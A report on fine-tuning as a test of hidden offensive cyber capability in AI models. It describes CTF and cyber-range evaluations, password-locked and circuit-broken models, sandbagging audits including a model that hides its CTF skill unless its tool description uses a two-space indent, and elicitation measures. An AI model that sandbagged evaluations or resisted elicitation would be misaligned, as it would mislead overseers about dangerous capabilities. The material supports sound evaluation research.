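# Fine-tuning as a test of hidden offensive cyber capability in AI models

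## Why evaluators fine-tune a model before judging its cyber risk

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a narrower set of examples or tasks. This changes the model's behavior somewhat and sometimes changes its abilities. Companies mostly fine-tune models to improve a product. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities at AI companies and at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), fine-tune a model on hacking tasks before its release to see how good at hacking an attacker could make it.

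Evaluators fine-tune a model first because a failed test is ambiguous. A model that fails to break into a practice server may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but have refused the request, misused the tools or stopped too early. In the second case, a more patient person could get it to succeed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also separates competence, which is having the ability, from performance, which is showing it. Because the risk depends on competence, a test that records only performance can understate it.

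A capability is *latent* if the model has it but does not show it by default. Evaluators *elicit* a latent capability when they bring it out, and *teach* a capability when the training itself creates it.

### Puzzles, ranges and repeated attempts

Much of the evidence on models' hacking skill comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security puzzles that people also solve in competitions. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, in which the model gets a task description and a few files and has to submit a hidden string, the flag. The files might hold an encrypted message or a small program with a flaw in it. Because a computer can check the submitted string, CTFs are easy to run by the hundred and convenient to train on.

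Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must chain many attack steps, so they are closer to a real intrusion than a short puzzle is. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing one is far from proof that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

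A language model by itself only produces text. To let it attempt a CTF or a range, evaluators put it inside a scaffold. This software passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, keeps a record of earlier steps and imposes a workflow.

Results vary from run to run, so evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k (*Pass@K Policy Optimization*, 2025). A model that solves a puzzle one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. Which figure matters depends on the target. Wei and colleagues point out that someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program can start over as often as they like, while a login page may lock the account after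 a few failures.

### Why a test score is only a lower bound

When a model solves a task without cheating, evaluators have a lower bound on its ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a failure does not give them an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has elicited a model's best performance. More training, a better scaffold or a new way of using the model might turn the failure into a success.

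An older example shows the effect of scaffolding clearly because the model never changed. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities on a benchmark of buffer overflows (flaws that let a program's input spill into memory where it does not belong). Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a different scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could retry. The 5% score had therefore understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do on the benchmark by a factor of twenty.

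Evaluators call this under-elicitation, which means testing a model so weakly that its score falls well short of what it can do. It continued after GPT-4 Turbo. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved around 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. No model AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that stops at 2 million tokens would count all of these as failures. A newer version of a model can also change the estimate. In May 2026, AISI found that a later checkpoint (saved state) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

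A decision about release needs an upper bound on a model's ability, but a test score gives only a lower bound. Developers' safety frameworks and some laws set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. If a model's real ability is above the threshold but its score is below, the developer will release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the kind of gap that might matter: a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.

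The harm from such a mistake depends on who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and gives users access through an interface, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban people, or withdraw the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested. Anyone can download, run and retrain the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back. Testing only the released version of an open-weight model therefore leaves out the many versions people can make by retraining it.

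Fine-tuning is useful in a test because no search for clever prompts can cover every possible prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators also alter the model's weights, as fine-tuning does, or its internal activations, to put it under more strain than an ordinary user could. The paper borrows this principle from safety engineering, where builders design for loads several times greater than a building should ever carry.

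Even fine-tuning cannot find an absolute ceiling on a model's capability. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call that ceiling increasingly elusive and report that developers now more often ask what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. The resulting bound applies to a particular kind of attacker, and may be far lower for a student than for an intelligence service. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some of what a description of the attacker has to cover: skill at working with models, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power.

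### What the training can change

Evaluators fine-tune models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example solutions produced by people or a stronger model, such as records of successful attempts at CTF challenges. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training reinforces whatever led to success. This needs no example solutions, only tasks and a way to check the results, but the model learns little if it never succeeds. With either method, evaluators test the model on tasks they kept out of the training data, called held-out tasks, so that it cannot score well by remembering answers.

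Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on held-out tasks by making it more willing to attempt them. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal counts as a failure even if the model knows how to do the task. Refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily.

Fine-tuning can also help the model use skills it already has. An agent may correctly analyze a vulnerability and still fail to capture the flag because it mistypes a tool's command format, waits an hour for a program that will never finish, or submits its first guess without checking. A little fine-tuning may correct these errors without adding any knowledge of security.

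Fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills, such as recognising a type of flaw it could not recognise before or carrying out an attack method it had never put together.

Evaluators know from experience that removing a model's refusals and training it in a domain can both contribute to a higher score. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) treat the two as separate threats and attribute a rise in biology scores partly to each.

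An invented case shows how little the score alone reveals. A model solves 20 of 100 held-out CTF challenges. After fine-tuning on other challenges it solves 45. Here are three histories that would produce exactly those numbers:

- The original model refused 25 challenges that it could have solved. Training removed the refusals and did nothing else.
- The original model never refused. In 25 of its failures it found the flaw and then ran out of time or botched a command, and training made it tidier.
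- The original model had no idea how to attack those 25 challenges. The training set contained related ones, and the model learned a technique from them that carried over.

Evaluators can rule out memorised answers by testing the model on tasks held out of training. This doesn't help them tell whether fine-tuning taught the model a new technique, gave it a better habit or removed its inclination to refuse, because any of these will carry over to new tasks.

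Willingness is the easiest of the three to isolate. An evaluator can count refusals in the transcripts, or train the refusals away and measure again before the model gets any practice on CTFs. If the model then solves 38, willingness accounts for 18 points of the 25-point rise. The other 7 are harder to explain. Transcripts help when the model failed because it mangled a command, but they help less when it wandered off and gave up, since it may have run out of ideas. AISI had this problem with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that stalled partway through "The Last Ones". The record of its progress didn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the more general ability to keep a long plan going.

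Evaluators can also run the original model many more times. If it solves one of the seven remaining challenges twice in 200 attempts, it already had some of the skill, and training made it reliable. If it solves none, the evaluator learns less, because a model with a latent capability can behave just like a model without it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make this point about behaviour before training in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, which is why they look for a formal measure of what the training contributes.

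A score that stayed at 20 after fine-tuning would also have been ambiguous, because the model might have had no hidden capability or the evaluators might have trained it badly.

### Bounding the attacker and bounding the model

The safety researcher Joshua Clymer distinguishes two uses of elicitation. *Human-bounding* elicitation, the kind discussed so far, aims to establish an upper limit on what a human adversary could get a model to do by prompting it, building a scaffold for it or retraining it. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation aims to establish a limit on what the model might do on its own once deployed, when it may encounter situations that trigger behaviour testing did not reveal.

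Evaluators may run the same fine-tuning for both purposes, but they need a different argument for each to get from the result to a bound. For the human adversary, they mostly compare labour and skill. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, gives a believable bound if it has more people, money and expertise than the attackers it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch a lone terrorist, but not the whole machine-learning research community over the next three years. This is a problem for open-weight models, because downloaded copies remain available while training and scaffolding methods improve. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators may need tools that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, and that evaluators lose most of this advantage if the weights are published or leaked.

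A stronger red team gives much less assurance about a model acting on its own, partly because the model might be sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. To rule this out with fine-tuning, an evaluator has to argue that a model holding back on the test would also have held back during training, that the training penalised this, and that the penalty removed it. Each step can fail. A model might underperform only on a few important tasks that the training set misses. Or the example solutions might be worse than what the model could do by its own methods, so that imitating them hides the difference. Barnett and Thiergart see a harder limit, which is that evaluators can train on known kinds of vulnerability but have no examples of kinds that no human has discovered.

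The invented model's 45 challenges would therefore be fair evidence of what an attacker with a training budget like the evaluators' could do, but rather weaker evidence of the most the model could do unprompted.

### Why it matters whether the skill was already there

If the skill was latent, other people can probably elicit it too. Donoway and colleagues argue that a small amount of data and computing may be enough to elicit a latent capability, which puts it within reach of actors with few resources, while a capability the model must be taught has a higher and more predictable information barrier. For an open-weight release, this difference largely determines who the relevant attackers are. A developer that finds latent hacking skill should assume that almost anyone who downloads the model can use it. If the skill came from a large private collection of solved challenges, an attacker would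 need a comparable collection, the expertise to build one, or the money for a long run of trial and error.

That barrier may not last. Goemans and colleagues observe that once a method for building a scaffold is known, it spreads freely. The same presumably applies to training data and to an open-weight model that somebody has already retrained and put online, so later users can avoid nearly all the expense of teaching a model themselves.

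Whether fine-tuning brings out existing skill or teaches new skill also affects how far to trust the evaluators' score. If it only brings out existing skill, the score should climb quickly and then level off, and an attacker who trains for longer should gain little. If it teaches new skill, the score depends on how much good training material the evaluators had. An attacker with more hacking tasks could exceed a score that was still climbing when the evaluators ran out of them.

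## Recovering capabilities that were hidden on purpose

When fine-tuning raises an ordinary model's score, an evaluator usually can't check what the model could do before. Some researchers have avoided this problem by hiding a capability themselves. They train a model to do badly at something it can do well, then try to restore its performance and measure how much returns. Because they know the model has the capability, a low score afterwards means that the elicitation failed.

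### How to lock a model

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid capabilities on purpose because they knew of only a few natural cases to study. They count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well, where "reasonable" means that the prompt doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

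A password-locked model possesses a capability in this sense but shows it only when the prompt contains a password. For a programming task, the team built one in these steps:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder, an open-weight model, on solutions written by GPT-4. This strong copy had the skill they wanted to hide.
2. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a much smaller and worse model, to imitate the strong copy. It did this poorly, but it learned to make a proper attempt at each problem.
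3. They trained the original Deepseek-7B-Coder to imitate both. If a problem came with the password, the model learned to answer like the strong copy. If the password was missing or wrong, it learned to answer like the weak model.
4. They tried to restore the strong performance without using the password, by fine-tuning the locked model on a separate set of problems.

The password was an innocuous sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The team used the locked model's score with the password as the ceiling for judging each method.

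They did the same for competition mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions (the MMLU benchmark), and code critiques, in which a model explains what is wrong with a piece of code. None of these is a hacking task, and models of about 7 billion parameters are tiny by current standards.

### How little training it took

Fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that call for a long answer. It's hard to see how a model could learn to program from one correct program, so it must already have had nearly all of the recovered ability. Recovering performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

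Training on reference critiques never brought the model's code critiques up to the ceiling, but training on demonstrations from the strong copy did. So a correct demonstration can still be bad to train on if the model can't imitate it well.

Unlocking also spread to problems that the demonstrations did not cover. In mathematics, 512 examples from a single category or difficulty level worked as well as examples from the whole range. When the team locked one model on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations in one subject helped unlock the other, even if each had its own password. Unlocking spread less consistently between MMLU subjects. One interpretation the team offers is that "give the true answer" is more salient to the model than "give the true answer in biology".

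A lock added by fine-tuning may be only a thin layer on top of a finished model, so the team also tested models that had the lock from the start of training. These were very small models trained on a toy task of applying simple functions to digits. They could still be unlocked, but doing so took two to four times as much data.

### Weak demonstrations and bare rewards

Fine-tuning recovered less capability when the demonstrations were of lower quality. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their ceiling, no matter how many answers were used. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakens Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, including cyber, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

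They also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and critiques. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that training had almost no correct answers to reinforce. Models locked to produce random text gave it none. A little fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations beforehand often helped, because the model then produced some correct answers for training to reinforce.

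Fine-tuning on the weak model's own bad answers slightly improved performance on two of the four tasks. Training on bad answers shouldn't recover a well-hidden capability at all, so this result suggests that some of the capabilities were poorly hidden. The effect was far smaller than with good demonstrations, so it can't explain the main results.

A password lock is also a simple rule, and the model was only recently trained to give the strong answers behind it. Greenblatt and colleagues think real hidden capabilities may be harder to recover, and that their results are therefore less informative about ordinary under-elicitation than about deliberate underperformance.

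### Harder locks

In *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues made the hiding more robust by combining the password lock with circuit-breaking, a form of training that diverts a model's internal activations when the password is absent. They then compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs without changing its weights.

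*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results of Hofstätter and colleagues and puts them to a new test. Hofstätter and colleagues recovered hidden performance on multiple-choice questions with prompting and with fine-tuning, but not with steering. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked, and they recommended it.

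Steering has since worked on multiple-choice questions, contrary to the earlier verdict. Earlier steering pushed the activation in a chosen direction, whereas Le and colleagues set it to the value it takes when the model answers honestly. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. In one model they examined closely, accuracy stayed flat until the activation was about 60% of the way to its honest value and then jumped, which would explain why smaller pushes had no effect. The method also recovered nearly the whole gap on two of *The Elicitation Game*'s password-locked models, but only 44% on a third.

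On code, steering worked on three models specialised in programming but recovered only 39% of the gap on a general one. Le and colleagues had locked these models themselves, so their results do not contradict the finding that only fine-tuning unlocked the original coding models.

An evaluator would also struggle to use this kind of steering on an unfamiliar model, because it needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, and those examples must come from the same hiding mechanism. A steering direction that Le and colleagues fitted to models told to underperform recovered almost no performance in models trained to underperform.

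However, when Le and colleagues rebuilt the circuit-breaking lock, no method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the performance gap. With the password, the same model scored within four percentage points of its original level, so it still had the skill that fine-tuning had mostly failed to recover.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on the two types of locked model from *The Elicitation Game*. Each type came in a base version and an "instruct" version, which was further trained to follow instructions. They also tried their own method, which trains only selected attention heads, the components that move information between words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

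| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
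| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Guessing among four options would score 25%. Fine-tuning all the weights scored barely above that on the password-locked base model and below it on the instruct version, while putting five examples in the prompt raised both above 50%. Yet fine-tuning did well on the circuit-broken base model, which should have been harder. These results are nearly the opposite of what Le and colleagues found.

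The training data may explain part of it. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, whereas the locked models were built to hide knowledge about weapons and hacking. But training the selected heads recovered far more with the same number of demonstrations, so the training method also mattered a good deal. Results from fine-tuning all the weights also varied widely between runs. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model once, with one method, and sees no gain, that is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden capability.

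### A hacking skill behind a lock

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes the experiment closest to a cyber evaluation. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a blue team had to work out which. In the first round, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and inspect activations, but not train anything. It classified one of the five models correctly in that round, and two when training was allowed.

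One of the sandbaggers, which the red team named Oak, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter Llama on CTF challenges and behaved normally on other tasks. Its password was the indentation of its tool description. It showed its real skill if the indent was two spaces and hid it if the indent was the usual four.

The blue team ran out of time before it could fine-tune Oak on CTFs, so the researchers did this after the game. They trained the model on one transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a challenge, and Oak's score on 78 challenges rose by about 35 percentage points.

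Nothing else they trained it on had this effect. Demonstrations of general reasoning or ordinary programming did not change its CTF score. Training the sandbaggers to stop refusing harmful requests cut refusals almost to zero, but scores on the capability tests mostly fell, although some earlier studies had found that such training recovered hidden capabilities. An evaluator who removed Oak's refusals and then tested its hacking skill would have missed what it could do.

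The other sandbagger, Cedar, underperformed on nearly everything and was much easier to unlock. After training on a single answer to a graduate-level science question, it scored 17 points higher on CTFs. Training on one task unlocked others in Cedar because it had been underperforming on those too, as in the models that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked on several subjects. Oak underperformed in only one area, so training on other tasks had no underperformance to correct.

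### Should fine-tuning remove underperformance in general?

Locked models are artificial, so an evaluator also needs evidence or an argument that fine-tuning would work on a model that underperforms for some other reason. Clymer's argument for task-specific fine-tuning depends on the three premises described earlier, which hold better for some cyber tasks than for others.

**A model that would underperform on the test also underperforms in training.** With many tasks, evaluators can split them at random into a training set and a test set, and any habit of holding back should appear in both. This is much less certain with few tasks. If five of ten dangerous tasks go into training and the model holds back on only one of the ten, that one may well be in the test set.

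For cyber, the premise seems fairly sound for conclusions about CTFs, because evaluators have hundreds of them and the held-out challenges resemble the ones in training. It seems weaker for conclusions about intrusions into whole networks, because there are few cyber ranges to train on. CTF training might not change a model that held back only on long attacks, much as training on reasoning and programming did not change Oak.

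A model might also behave differently in training because it can distinguish the demonstrations from its own outputs. It could then imitate them faithfully but underperform again when generating its own answers. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model generates the attempts itself.

**The training signal penalizes underperformance.** Supervised fine-tuning does this only if the demonstrations are good enough. Taylor and colleagues could use transcripts from Claude Opus 4 because it was stronger than their locked models. A developer testing its best model may have no stronger model to copy from. Human experts can write demonstrations, but each one would be expensive for a range as long as "The Last Ones".

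Human solutions may also be a poor fit for a model. Clymer notes that on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training an agent to work like the experts could remove a habit that helps it. Taylor and colleagues have a similar concern that training a reasoning model on another model's transcripts might disrupt the style of working it has developed.

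CTFs have an advantage here because automatic checking lets evaluators use reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. The model gets the reward for any method that finds the flag, including one no human would have used, and gets nothing if it deliberately fails.

The check is crude, though, because a model that finds the flag after hours of clumsy, noisy attempts normally gets the same reward as one that finds it quickly and quietly. Training on flags alone would do little to bring out speed or stealth, which matter a good deal in a real attack. A task like finding the most damaging way into a company may have no flag to check.

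**Training removes the underperformance that it penalizes.** Clymer expects this because "don't hold back" is a simple change to make to a model, like "don't refuse", and models learn to stop refusing from very few examples. The single-demonstration results of Greenblatt and colleagues and of Taylor and colleagues fit this well, but the rebuilt circuit-broken model does not, since fine-tuning left most of its skill hidden. If a model underperforms only rarely, those cases add so little to the training error that training may not correct them.

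Reinforcement learning also has the weakness seen in the mathematics results. A model that deliberately failed every hard CTF would get zero reward each time, so training would have no successes to strengthen. Clymer thinks evaluators could often deal with this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that some specially trained models could resist elicitation by reinforcement learning.

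The argument is reasonably strong for CTFs if there are many similar challenges, the model solves some of them during training, and evaluators try demonstrations as well as rewards. It is much weaker for long intrusions, which evaluators worry about more.

### Gains in models that nobody locked

Clymer notes that all tests of this kind can show only whether a method gets a model back to a level someone has already seen it reach, not whether the model has skill beyond that level. For example, the password raised Oak's score on the CTF challenges by 13 points, while the single demonstration raised it by about 35.

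The password accounts for only 13 of those points, which leaves about 22 to explain. Remembering the demonstrated challenge could add little more than one point on a test of 78 challenges. The researchers also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test itself, which inflates the result somewhat. Most of the remainder could be ordinary under-elicitation, if the original Llama used the tools poorly and the transcript showed it how to use them. The scores are also consistent with the model having learned an approach to these puzzles that it didn't have before.

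Models that were not sandbagging improved too. One gained 10 points on hard science questions after a single demonstration, and the blue team still wrongly believed it was sandbagging on those questions. On tic-tac-toe, one demonstration raised most of the models' scores to nearly 100%. The opponent in that test always played the same way, so the demonstration taught the models moves that they only had to repeat.

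Researchers who lock a model know beforehand that it has the skill, so when fine-tuning raises the score to its old level, they can conclude that the training recovered the skill. An evaluator with an ordinary model can't tell from the same rise whether fine-tuning recovered a hidden skill or taught a new one. A latent capability would produce a large gain from very little training, but the tic-tac-toe players gained just as fast from a lesson.

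## Two ways to tell eliciting from teaching

An evaluator who fine-tunes an ordinary model has no password that would show what it could do beforehand. Researchers have proposed two substitutes. One is to measure how much the model had to learn during fine-tuning, on the theory that a model that already has a skill needs to learn very little. The other is to test whether the model could already reach the solution before fine-tuning, perhaps only once in several hundred attempts. The two methods can give opposite results for the same model. Most of the evidence for both comes from mathematics, programming and question answering.

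### How few numbers have to change

A simple way to limit what a model can learn is to let training change only a few of its parameters. Donoway and co-authors did this in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025). They trained small numbers of randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, they could recover. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the improvement. Training thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny share of a model with billions, recovered 95%. The relationship fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve and held across task formats, subjects, model families and sizes.

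A hundred numbers can't store much, so nearly everything behind the higher score must have been in the weights that training didn't change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by training only 13 parameters. Those parameters take up 26 bytes in total, enough for about 26 letters of text, which is too little to explain arithmetic.

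However, Morris and colleagues got this result only with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. An evaluator who had tried only supervised fine-tuning would have greatly overestimated how much the model had to learn. A parameter count is therefore an upper limit on what the model needed, and a better training method may lower it.

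### Counting bits instead

The number of trained parameters shows how much a model could have learned. Donoway and colleagues' measure, excess description length (EDL), quantifies in bits how much it actually learned.

It starts from the model's loss. For each question, a model assigns probabilities to the possible answers. If it gives the correct answer a probability of p, its loss on that example is −log₂ p bits. A correct answer that the model thought had a 1 in 16 chance costs 4 bits, and one it thought had a 71% chance costs about half a bit. For a training set of n examples:

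EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ is the model's loss on the first training example just before it trains on that example, ℓ₂ is its loss on the second just before it trains on the second, and so on. Each loss therefore measures how well the model predicts an answer it has not yet seen. L is the finished model's average loss on held-out examples of the same kind. If training goes through the data several times, only the first pass counts towards the sum, but later passes can still lower L.

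Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the untrained model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code that uses fewer bits for answers to which the model assigns higher probability, and after each answer they both train their copies on it. The length of her whole message is the sum of the losses. At the end Bob has the trained model, although Alice never sent him any weights. He would still need n × L bits to receive the answers to n new questions. Subtracting n × L from the length of Alice's message gives the amount of information the model gained from it about the task in general.

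Memorised answers don't add to the EDL. Suppose the answers are coin tosses. Each takes 1 bit to encode during training, and each new one still takes 1 bit afterwards, however well the model has memorised the old ones. With 100 examples, the EDL is 100 − 100 = 0 bits.

In a hypothetical case with 100 real examples, two models both start with a loss of 4 bits and finish at 0.5 bits.

The first model learns quickly. Its loss is 4 bits on each of the first two examples and 0.5 bits on each of the other 98, for a total of 8 + 49 = 57 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.5 = 50 bits leaves an EDL of 7 bits.

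The second learner's loss falls evenly from 4 bits on the first example to 0.5 on the last. The average is 2.25 bits, so the sum is 225 bits and the EDL is about 175.

A test before and after training would show the same improvement in both. The EDL differs by a factor of 25, because the fast learner needed only a hint about what to do and the steady learner got something from nearly every example. The difference is also visible if training stops early:

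| Training stops after | Fast learner | Steady learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 7 bits (0.7 per example) | about 2 bits (0.2 per example) |
| 100 examples | 7 bits (0.07 per example) | about 175 bits (1.75 per example) |

As the training set grows, the bits per example fall for the fast learner, because later examples add nothing, and rise for the steady learner. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as evidence of elicitation and an early rise as evidence of teaching. They expect the rise when a task has many separate parts. If a task involves 50 concepts that turn up at random, a model needs about 225 examples on average to see each one at least once, and until then it keeps failing on those it hasn't seen.

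They also offer an explanation for why a single example can have such a large effect. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can give all three answers may only be unsure which one the user wants, and one example is enough to show it.

### What the bit counts have found so far

*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that a few bits from a single example can often elicit a large part of a model's maximum performance if the model already has the capability. Teaching a model to perform at a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

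These comparisons would be circular if the only reason to call a task "elicitation" were that the model learned it from a few bits, so the controlled experiments matter more. Donoway and colleagues describe one in which the experimenters first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, written with an operator sign, and then measured how much information it needed to learn the target task. This earlier training cut the requirement by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the bits per example now followed the pattern for elicitation. Because the experimenters had taught the skill themselves, they knew what result the measure should give, much as with a password-locked model. In another check, they shuffled the answers at random, and the EDL fell to nearly zero.

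The models in this work were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and a 1-billion-parameter model called TinyStories, all small by current standards. Larger models probably follow the same pattern, but they also have more half-formed skills before fine-tuning, and it is hardest to separate eliciting from teaching for those skills.

### How a bit count can mislead

A model may have to learn how to present its answers as well as how to find them, and Donoway and colleagues warn that this can distort the early part of the measurement. Suppose every answer must begin with "The answer is", and the untrained model doesn't know this. The phrase might add 20 bits on the first example and almost nothing afterwards. The fast learner's total would then rise from 7 bits to about 27, so most of its EDL would come from learning the phrase. In a model that is being taught the skill,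 quick progress on the format can make the bits per example fall at first, as they do in elicitation, before the slower learning of the skill begins. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer.

EDL also depends on the training algorithm. A low learning rate, which changes the weights only slightly after each example, could spread the fast learner's adjustment over dozens of examples and bring its EDL much closer to 175 bits. Donoway and colleagues don't consider this a defect, because some algorithms get more out of the same data than others, and they advise keeping the algorithm fixed in any comparison. That works for comparing two tasks on one model, but it is less helpful to an evaluator who wants to know whether a skill is latent, since an attacker can choose a different algorithm.

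A low total can also hide an important change on a small share of questions. If training teaches a model a rule that saves 1 bit on 2% of questions, the average saving is only 0.02 bits per question. An evaluator looking at the total would hardly notice the change, even if those questions were the dangerous ones.

There is no agreed number of bits at which eliciting becomes teaching. Donoway and colleagues compare the EDL with the size of the improvement and with the number of parameters that training can change. Training restricted to a small set of parameters starts to do noticeably worse than full fine-tuning at around 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit per parameter for teaching. They found these thresholds by experiment and have no theory that predicts them.

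EDL's most serious limit for security work is that it needs labelled examples. Donoway and colleagues developed it for supervised fine-tuning and leave reinforcement learning to future work. A reward indicates that an attempt succeeded but provides no reference answer to predict, so the formula has nothing to add up. Even with reference solutions, a long task may have hundreds of good ones, and a model might give a low probability to one expert's sequence of commands merely because it would have done the same job in a different order.

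### What the untrained model could already reach

The second measure needs no labelled solutions, only a way to check whether an attempt worked. Li and Liu (2026) state the idea behind it most clearly in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, with a limited budget for sampling, searching and training. The limit matters because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so without it nearly any solution would count. Training that makes behaviours within the set more likely is elicitation, and training that changes the set is capability creation, which this report calls teaching.

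They borrow some mathematics from physics to show how far elicitation can go. Many training methods reward good answers while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result of such training is:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let β be 0.1. The multiplier for correct answers is then exp(10), or about 22,000. If the original model answered correctly once in 1,000 attempts, the new one would do so about 96% of the time. If it had answered correctly once in a billion attempts, the new one would succeed about once in 45,000.

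A model can go from almost never solving a problem to almost always solving it, even though training may only have multiplied a probability that was already there. Li and Liu call behaviours like this *tails*: an ordinary test misses them, but repeated sampling finds them. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, its chance of solving the problem is 0.1% in one attempt (pass@1) and about 64% in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024). *Basins* are behaviours that the model already produces reliably. *Barriers* are behaviours that require a chain of unlikely intermediate steps. A model rarely completes the whole chain in one attempt, so the training process has to generate attempts differently, for instance by rewarding useful steps or letting the model search from partial solutions. Behaviours with effectively no probability need new information from outside the model.

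On this view, the name of the training method doesn't determine whether it elicits a capability or teaches one. Supervised fine-tuning can create a capability if the demonstrations come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning can be pure elicitation if it only amplifies the model's own rare successes. Li and Liu say that accessible support has no single correct estimate. In practice, researchers mostly estimate it using pass@k with k in the hundreds.

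### Does reinforcement learning extend that reach?

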